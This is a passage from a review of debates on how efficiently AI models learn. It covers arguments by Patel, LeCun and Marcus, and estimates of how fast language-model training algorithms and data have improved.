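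Patel calculates from Chinchilla's scaling law that even an infinitely large model would need only about 10 times less text to reach the same error. That is far short of the factor of a million needed to close the gap, which some people expect larger models to do. At the best split of a compute budget, the error due to limited model size is β/α times the error due to limited text. An infinitely large model would remove the first error, so a developer could cut the text until the second error equalled the old total. This reduces the text by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is 8.5 with the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and about 7 with the corrected ones. Patel rounds the result to 10.

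The calculation is right, but it covers only the text needed to reach a given loss, not the number of examples a trained model needs to learn a new skill, which is what most people mean by learning quickly. Several critics similarly object that Patel compares the wrong learning loops. An adult who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years or more seeing and moving. The comparable stage for a model begins after pretraining, when it learns from its prompt or from a short period of practice. Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how much people depend on earlier experience. They disguised a simple video game, for example by making ladders and enemies hard to recognise. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the disguised one.

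ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence for this reply. Each private game was new to both the people and the model, and GPT-6 Astra learned to win in fewer actions than the people did. On these games, the gap between people and the model was gone three months after Patel's essay. But people learn the games in minutes, whereas Patel's point about the hundreds of experts concerns skills that take months or years. Nobody has shown that a model can acquire a deep skill, such as expert chess, from its prompt alone.

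Patel accepts that inefficient learning may not matter commercially. A company pays once to teach a model a common task and then spreads the cost over billions of uses. Inefficiency matters more in jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems.

Human brains show that a more efficient way of learning is possible, which is a reason to think that better algorithms exist. But they don't show how long it will take to find one or what hardware it would need. Some people expect it to run on very little hardware, while others think the brain saves data by replaying and imagining experience, which would take more processing per example on a computer.

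### Learning on the job, and reliability

Developers fix a model's parameters before release. What the model learns during a task stays in its context window and is lost when the conversation ends, unless software has saved notes. A new employee, by contrast, keeps improving for months. People disagree about how heavily further progress depends on such *continual learning*. Patel has cited its absence as a reason to doubt that general AI is close, while thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical about many of his points.

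GPT-6 Astra learned much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its thoughts than with one that didn't, though its parameters were the same in both. Some of what looks like an inability to learn is therefore a lack of memory, which engineers can supply without changing the network. This small experiment didn't test how well that works for a job that lasts a year, when the useful experience no longer fits into any summary. Such a job may require updating the parameters themselves, which some newer methods attempt.

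A separate complaint is that a model may be able to do a task but fail too often to be trusted with it. METR's 50% time horizon measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, a success rate few employers would accept. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the same chance of failing in each hour of work. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. A constant failure rate is a crude assumption, but the example shows that a model with a long 50% horizon may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

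The same arithmetic also gives a reason for optimism. Under this assumption, the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does, so models would become reliable later without a separate breakthrough. They would not if some errors had causes that don't shrink with scale. Majumdar and OpenAI's researchers have argued that missing information in the prompt and tests that reward guessing are two such causes.

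### LeCun and the data a child sees

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, also starts from how children learn, but he counts the data they receive through their eyes. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes by sight alone. That is about as much as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

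LeCun also argues that children learn from this stream how objects move, fall and hide one another, and that text barely describes such things because everyone already knows them. He concludes that a system trained mainly on text can't reach human-level intelligence, however large it is. He thinks machines should learn from video and other sensory data, and predict abstract descriptions of what happens next rather than the next word or pixel.

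The count of bytes is the weakest part of the argument. One moment of vision looks much like the next, so the useful information is far less than 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun replies that this redundancy is what lets a learner predict one part of a scene from another. Patel's essay puts a child's sensory experience at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and raises the stronger objection that blind and deaf people receive a fraction of the usual sensory data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Sight therefore can't be required for learning about the world, though it may be one way to do it.

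The claim that models trained mostly on text fail to grasp physical events is also less certain than it used to be. Several games in ARC-AGI-3 rely on intuitions about gravity, momentum and bouncing, and models received them only as grids of numbers, though the games are still very simple worlds. LeCun's argument is stronger in robotics. Patel notes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

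LeCun and Patel can't both be right about how much data a child learns from. If all of a child's visual data counts, the child has seen as much data as a language model, and Patel's million-fold gap disappears. If most of it doesn't count, the gap remains but LeCun's first premise is false. Both make the weaker claim that children learn in some way that current methods do not reproduce.

### Marcus and the limits of generalisation

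The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that people learn rules that apply to anything. For example, someone who sees a few numbers copied unchanged can copy any number. Marcus showed that a simple neural network could fail at this. Trained to copy only even binary numbers, which end in 0, it also wrote a final 0 when given an odd number.

He argues from such cases that neural networks generalise well to examples that resemble their training data and badly to examples that do not. In his view, more data and larger networks widen the range of examples they handle well, but some examples will always fall outside it. Because the world keeps producing unfamiliar cases, he thinks scaling will never be enough, and that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

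*Faith and Fate* comes close to directly confirming the middle step. GPT-3 mastered multiplication up to the sizes it was trained on and failed just beyond them. The problem with the argument is that nobody can say in advance where a model's range ends. When a model fails, a defender of the argument can say the case was outside its range, and when it succeeds, that something similar must have been in the training data. ARC-AGI-3 left less room for such explanations, because its designers made the private games unfamiliar before any model tried them, and GPT-6 Astra still succeeded.

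Another reply is that a model's training range can become wide enough for most purposes. Much of the demand for software and office work is for familiar tasks, and developers can extend the range to new tasks by training on them. On this view, Marcus's boundary exists but has little effect on what models can usefully do.

Models have also begun to use the kind of tools that Marcus recommends, by writing programs, running them and using the results. When researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code while it played the ARC-AGI-3 games, it built its own search programs and rule-based simulations. Marcus could fairly count this as support for combining networks with symbols. But the network learned to write these programs through the same training that he considered insufficient. His argument therefore applies to the network working alone, and is little guide to the limits of a network that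 can write and run programs.

### From a failed test to a limit of the method

A failed test shows that certain models, with certain prompts and software, could not do a task. Calling this a limit of the method means predicting that later models built the same way will also fail, which can only be tested on those models. Testing models of very different sizes can make the prediction more credible. If larger models can handle steadily harder versions of the task, the failure shows how far current models have progressed, and still larger ones may do better. If larger models can handle only slightly harder versions, increasing their size further is unlikely to help much.

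Xu and colleagues' planning task is the best example in this section of an ability that hardly improves as models get larger. Qwen3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as their smallest transformer, but it learned to plan only two more steps without writing them down. This could be a real limit of training on final answers. It held for models up to GPT-5.4, though models released since March 2026 may do better. The limit applies only when a model can't write out its steps.

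Passing a test that earlier models failed is also weaker evidence against limits than it seems. Critics publish tests that current models fail, so any improvement will turn some of those failures into passes. That record is a good reason to doubt the next claim that models will never do something, but it can't show that every remaining weakness will be overcome, because critics keep working on the ones that remain. Developers also train models towards famous tests, so a pass may come from practice on similar problems. The strongest evidence of a new ability is a pass on problems that nobody could have prepared for, and even ARC-AGI-3 meets that standard only to the extent that its games can be trusted to have stayed secret.

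## Estimates of how fast algorithms have improved

Several groups have tried to measure how much changes in training methods have improved language models, since a fast and steady record of improvement would be a reason to expect more. They agree that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen quickly, but their central estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold.

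### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later a new method reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If the laboratory trains a model with the new method and 10²⁵ FLOP, the model will be as good as one trained with the old method and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run's *effective compute* is therefore 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute actually used multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain.

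The figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example comes from extending the old method's scaling curve, since nobody trained the old method with that much compute. It assumes that the new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which is often false. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that switching from the 2020 scaling advice to Chinchilla's cut compute by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2, but by a factor of 4 for one the size of PaLM (540 billion parameters).

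Most estimates also include the effect of better training data, which the methods can't separate from better algorithms. Anson Ho, who worked on several of the estimates, now prefers the term "software progress" for this reason.

### Following the cheapest model that reaches a score

The most direct way to measure progress is to choose a level of performance, list the models that have reached it, and estimate the compute used to train each one. Researchers then keep only the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly improvement.

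The estimated rate depends heavily on the performance level chosen. Ho and colleagues tried this method in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They found that the compute needed to match GPT-2's error at predicting text halved every 5.9 months, a reduction of about fourfold a year. For Megatron-LM, another model from 2019, it halved every 14.9 months, a reduction of less than twofold a year.

The lines also pass through few points, sometimes only two or three, so one unusual model can produce an absurd slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through these two models implies that algorithms improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year. The gap almost certainly reflects differences in how the two companies used their compute, because a month of research doesn't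 make algorithms five times as efficient.

### Fitting a formula to many models

A statistical fit can use every model whose training details are public, including those that set no records. Ho and colleagues started in 2024 from the Chinchilla scaling law. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as enlarging the model and its training text, so that each of the p parameters and n tokens counts for more in a later model. This gives

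L = H + a·(p·e^(ut))^(−α) + b·(n·e^(vt))^(−β),

where t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v are the rates at which parameters and tokens become more effective. Training compute is proportional to p times n, so effective compute grows at the rate u + v. The fit put this sum at about 1.0. Effective compute therefore multiplied by about 2.7 each year, and the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months.

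The data came from over 400 models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on three standard collections of text. About 231 had enough information to use. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version predicted these models well. It drops the irreducible loss H because the data could not determine it. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to an improvement of roughly 1.8 to 6 times a year. When Ho later recalculated the interval with updated data, it widened to 1.5 to 64 times a year, around the same central estimate of 3.

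Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms contributed a little over a third of the growth in effective compute. But Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain as large as 10,000 times in their data. About 80% of the models with known compute were trained with less than 10²² FLOP, at most a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Ho explained in a 2024 blog post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, that this kind of fit avoids choosing a performance level, but needs more good data than usually exists and assumes a formula that is unlikely to be exactly true.

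### Putting benchmark scores on one scale

Error at predicting text doesn't measure most of what people care about, and any single benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. To avoid both problems, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of C − D, so a model is predicted to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. They fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

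They then assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k·ln F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute improves performance, and b measures the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a generation are built in the same way and differ mainly in size, so the differences in their performance show the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

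This figure depends on only 12 models, four in each generation. Across the generations, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 and the estimated yearly improvements were 4, 5 and 20 times, with confidence intervals that together run from 1 to 50. A low k leads to a high estimate of progress because, if more compute improves models only a little, better methods must account for most of the gains. The unusually low k came from LLaMA 3.1, and Ho and colleagues could not explain it.

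They also tried other analyses of the same data. Estimating k from all the models together gave an improvement of 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. This is probably too low, because later models tend to be both larger and better designed, and the fit attributes some of the gains from better design to compute. A simple regression on compute and date gave 20 times a year. Tracking the least compute needed to reach each of ten levels of ability gave a median of 10 times a year, with individual levels ranging from 2 to 400. Much of the disagreement about the rate comes from the choice of analysis, so new benchmark scores alone wouldn't settle it.

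### Catching up is easier than leading

The rates above combine two kinds of progress, matching an existing model with less compute and improving on the best model with the same compute. Matching is easier because the first laboratory to reach a level of ability shows that it is possible, and later developers can train on the outputs of its model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. By the usual definition this is a compute-equivalent gain of over 30, but it did not produce a model better than the teacher.

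*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, directly measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score falls. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. At score levels five points apart, it tracks the models trained with the least compute from March 2023 to September 2025. The median rate was a 16-fold reduction per year. An average weighted by how informative each level seemed was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

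The post's sanity check compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which implies that efficiency improved about 40-fold per year. The newer model reasons at length, which raises its scores and makes it more expensive to run. But the two base models were also very close in ability, so reasoning can't explain all of the saving in training compute.

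The rates at individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The steepest line began with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that the result was largely due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers he thought had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. The post's author removed both models and still got a median of 16 times a year and a weighted average of 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. His objections about training towards benchmarks and leaked test questions still stand.

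The post's author and Shah disagreed more about the method than about the future. The author forecast that matching the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release would take a twentieth of the original compute, and Shah forecast about a thirteenth. Shah also agreed that 3 times a year is too low an estimate for catch-up. The author's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

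### What the range means

In 2026 Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and gave his own best guess, which covers post-training as well as pretraining.

| Estimate | What it measures | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error at predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, as recalculated |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability across 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
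| MIRI | Catch-up on an index of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | Judgement from all the evidence | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The gap between the low and high ends of Ho's range widens as progress compounds. Over three years, algorithms would improve 8-fold at 2 times a year, 1,000-fold at 10 times and 125,000-fold at 50 times. The compute used for notable models grows about 70-fold over three years at its recent pace. Better algorithms would therefore matter much less than growth in compute at the bottom of Ho's range, and far more at the top.

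If the compute needed falls by a factor of 2, 10 or 50 a year, then after three years, matching a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's scale, would take 2.5 × 10²⁴, 2 × 10²² or 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Models in 2022 needed about 60 times the last amount to do better than guessing on MMLU. The last figure is therefore hard to believe, which suggests that a rate near 50 can't last long, even for catching up with existing models.

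The range also matters to governments that set regulatory thresholds by training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites rates of improvement from threefold to sixtyfold a year as a threat to these thresholds. At the lowest rate, a developer could match a given model with a tenth of the compute after about two years, and at the highest rate after less than seven months.

### Laboratories differ, and they choose their own compute

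The 2024 formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that each decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments.

If a laboratory with excellent methods can lead the field with a modest run while its rivals need huge runs to keep up, large runs have mediocre results in the data. The fit then underestimates the effect of scale and credits too much of the improvement to time, its proxy for better algorithms. If the laboratories with the best methods also do the largest runs, the fit makes the opposite error. In Whitfill's simulation, where the true rate was 45% a year, the standard fit gave 93% in a case of the first kind and 16.5% in a case of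 the second.

Whitfill also found a sign that the estimated rate of progress is more likely to be too high than too low. The exponent for data was about 0.37 in the controlled Chinchilla experiments, which kept the algorithms fixed, but 0.04 in the 2024 fit. This exponent is in the denominator of the estimated rate, so as a first pass he suggests that the rate is about nine times too high. If that were right, the compute needed to reach a given error would halve about every six years, not every eight months.

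The two exponents may differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the size of their models, most of which lie in a range where steep and shallow scaling curves look alike. A halving time of six years is also hard to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, and Ho's review estimates the improvement between them at a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Whitfill himself, with two co-authors, later estimated a factor of about 3 a year, with an interval from 2 to 40. Still, Ho called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper. Whitfill proposes experiments that deliberately vary the compute or the algorithm.

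### The missing half: post-training

The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training by design. The later ones include its benefits because they use the scores of finished models, but companies rarely publish how much compute post-training took, so these estimates mostly compare a finished model's ability with its pretraining compute. The MIRI post assumes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of its models, though not for Grok 4. That assumption becomes less accurate as post-training grows. The post also uses each model's score at its highest reasoning setting without counting the compute used to generate answers, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is offset by extra compute when people use the model.

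Ho and Arden Berg tried to separately measure the effect of reasoning training, the largest recent change in post-training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compares reasoning models with similar models that lack this training, and estimates how much more pretraining compute the other models would have needed to get the same scores. The estimate was roughly ten times as much on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and MATH, a set of competition math problems. About half of the benefit remained when the reasoning models answered without thinking at length, which suggests that the training itself had improved them.

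It is difficult to find pairs of models that differ only in reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in other ways too. The gain also varied between benchmarks, and Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. A one-time tenfold gain also can't be read as a yearly rate. Ho's review found no reliable estimate of how fast post-training as a whole improves. Anthropic's published figure of threefold a year is informal, and Anthropic gave no reasoning for it.

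### Why a past rate does not predict the next discovery

Both formulas assume that methods improve at a constant rate, so they would produce a steady yearly figure even if all the progress had come in a few jumps. Ho and colleagues looked for changes in the rate by splitting their 2012–2023 data at different years. Only a split at the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, made a pronounced difference, but they had too little data to detect modest changes. They also estimated that the transformer alone gave the same improvement as using about 7 times as much compute (with an interval from 3 to 46), which is nearly two years of average progress.

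An average rate of improvement is little help in predicting when the next such idea will come. Suppose a discovery that gives a tenfold improvement arrives about once every five years. It contributes a factor of about 1.6 a year to the long-run average, but most years have no such discovery. A forecast of next year's progress based on the average will usually be too high and occasionally far too low.

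Small improvements are more regular, but they may not accumulate forever. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical blog post, argues that many of them tune a model to particular chips or a particular size. Engineers always have more of this work to do because the hardware and the models keep changing, but the gains for each setup are limited and can't grow exponentially. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2024 that progress could slow if researchers had already found the easy improvements, or speed up if companies invested more in the search.

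Past progress also happened while compute was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, discoveries could slow when compute growth slows. The gains from reasoning also depended on rapid growth in compute, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warned in 2025, as Ord did, that compute for reasoning training would soon be unable to grow faster than training compute as a whole.

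Compute-equivalent gain also can't measure some discoveries, because it is defined only when the old method could have reached the same result with more compute. On GPQA, reasoning improved results about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have. But no amount of pretraining compute is known to match what reasoning achieved on ARC-AGI-1. If current methods have a limit that no amount of compute can overcome, the discovery that gets past it will be of this kind, and past declines in the compute needed for training don't show how often such discoveries happen.

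## Experiments that trace where the improvement came from

The estimates in the previous section come from models that companies and universities happened to train, so they give a rate of improvement but don't show which changes produced it. Researchers can test this by training two models that differ in one respect and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues did this for network design and training procedure, and traced most of the gain to the transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also varied the training text, and traced most of the gain to better data.

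### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for the years up to 2023. (The figures here come from the latest version of the Gundlach paper, and earlier commentary quotes larger totals.) They built a transformer with 3.6 million parameters from standard current components, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This was the lowest loss that every version could reach, though at that loss a model gives the typical correct token a probability of only about 0.5%.

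Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17. Rotary encoding, a way of marking the order of the tokens, gave a gain of 1.44. The AdamW optimiser, which decides how far to adjust each parameter, gave a gain of 1.67 over a simpler predecessor. The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it. Three common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

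These gains overlap. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard network before 2017, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9. They also reverted four components at once, which should have cut efficiency by a factor of 3.55 but cut it by only 1.33, or 2.7 if one compares individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They think this is because the parts suit each other. A Model T engine might run worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in the Model T, so swapping engines would overstate the modern engine's contribution. Multiplying gains from separate papers will probably overstate the total in the same way.

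Some changes are hard to test in so small a model, so Gundlach and colleagues used other people's results for them. They allow a factor of about 2 for *mixture-of-experts* networks, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, about 3 for better text and about 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the historical estimate.

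### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family. The exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

Because of this small difference, a transformer needs compute proportional to only C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with compute C. Its compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as C^0.28, almost doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The measured gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. An improvement whose gain grows with compute is *scale-dependent*. The refinements made after 2017 were not scale-dependent, since a transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same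 as the modern one's, and changing the optimiser made little difference to the exponent either.

The gain from correcting the 2020 scaling advice also depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. Their result implies a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and 46 times at 10²⁵. Nobody knows which developers followed the older advice, so these figures are potential gains.

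They then extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the trend for notable models had reached by 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, with the 2020 scaling advice | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Refinements whose gain doesn't grow, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
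| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms because the gains multiply, so their logarithms add. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The combined gain would still have to be 6.5 times larger to reach 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better text, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the gap.

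The weak point of the estimate is its extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figures lie about 100,000 times beyond that. Ho, reviewing an earlier version for Epoch AI, called this "heroically extrapolating". If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, and the curves still agreed with the measurement at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360. In either case the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, so that conclusion is much safer than the total itself.

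Tuning could also change the exponents. Researchers spent years finding the best way to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better settings might give LSTMs a steeper curve. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), differences between architectures can nearly disappear in models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, with careful tuning of every model. Researchers usually tune an old method less than the new one they want to promote, which makes the measured gains too large.

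Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that the effect of major architecture changes might depend on scale. They trained two transformers, with about 50 and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each, and counted how many steps an altered version needed to match the unaltered one. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

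| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the calculation. Both hurt the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one, as the theory predicts. But the combined gain from layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which Sanderson and colleagues class as independent of compute, fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps the larger model needs to finish training. The results are good evidence that gains change with scale,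 but they don't support a clean division between gains that depend on compute and gains that don't.

### Progress measured against what?

Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the measured yearly rate of progress can be positive even when nobody improves the method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design, each trained with more compute than the one before. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so the efficiency gain measured against LSTMs rises by about 63% a year and is more than 11 times as large after five years. Measured against *dense* transformers, in which every token uses the whole network, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress is zero.

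Both figures are correct. The first measures how much worse off a developer would be if they had stayed with LSTMs. The second measures how much the method itself improved over the period, which is what most people mean by algorithmic progress. Estimates that begin in 2012 implicitly use the first kind of comparison, and they can keep rising for years after the last important discovery. A forecaster who extends such an estimate counts some of the growth in compute twice.

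The zero in this example depends on the gain from mixture-of-experts staying at 2 times as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two scaling studies that found larger gains, 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the gain grew with compute. Their results differ too much to give a reliable growth rate. But if the gain does grow with compute, measured progress would also be positive against dense transformers, and scale-dependent changes would make up more than 88% of the total.

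### Better text as the source of the gains

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed and measured error at predicting text of the same kind, so their method can't detect progress that came from choosing better text. A few months before their study appeared in 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains came from better text.

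Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and contains vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to the tasks that developers test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. He also cites the amount spent on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which label data for AI developers, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year.

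Millidge based this judgement on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed an experiment to test it. A researcher would train models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new text, using the same compute, and see whether the change in recipe or the change in text made more difference. Patel and Han ran a larger version of this experiment in September 2026.

The experiments used one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a crawl of the whole web. The researchers trained combinations of recipes and collections with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, looking for the best model size at each compute budget. Because loss isn't comparable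 across collections, they compared the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, or about 1.51 times a year. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much, or about 1.24 times a year. Changing both together was equivalent to about 15 times as much compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is less than the 44 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

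Patel and Han describe the gains from the recipe and the text as mostly independent, because a sum of one effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores. That is true of scores, but measured in compute the gains overlap heavily, much as the gains from the transformer's components did.

Patel and Han expect that a different benchmark would have given very different figures. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with general questions in ordinary English. The ranking might well reverse on a programming test.

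Scale is the other main caveat. GPT-4 took at least a million times as much compute as their largest runs. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, while a very large model may do better with all the available text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports this with scaling experiments in which compute was plentiful and text was scarce. With enough compute, models did best on unfiltered text, and large models even benefited from text that looked poor. The gain of 12 may therefore shrink at commercial scale, but the 3.7 may grow, because some of the changes to the recipe mainly help large models.

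Patel and Han also argue that compute-equivalent gain is the wrong measure of what model research achieved. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much of the research consisted of fixing these problems. Their copy of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on one of the collections. An old recipe that fails at a large scale has no compute-equivalent there, so compute-equivalent gain leaves out this achievement.

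A rougher estimate gives a similar split. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* starts from nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73 in 2026, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving. The post divides this into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better training text, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for engineering tuned to the chips. The factors were chosen to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so they show that an informed sceptic finds Patel and Han's result believable but don't independently confirm it.

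The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gundlach and colleagues start from 2012, so their period includes the arrival of the transformer, while Patel and Han start in 2019, after it. One group measured prediction error and the other measured test scores, which depend much more on the choice of text. Fogelson, a co-author of the MIT paper, cautioned that the paper doesn't claim that data must fill the remaining gap, or that data explains improvements in capability more broadly.

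The period Patel and Han cover is more relevant to the years since GPT-4. Ho also finds better data the more convincing explanation of recent gains, because capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods need in order to produce gains.

### What this implies for future progress

If these experiments are right, most of the improvement in pretraining efficiency came from one new architecture, one correction to the scaling advice and a steady effort to select better text, while the many small changes to the transformer contributed little. The historical estimates may therefore be a poor guide to how fast new algorithms will arrive, because they mostly reflect how far a few old discoveries had been extended.

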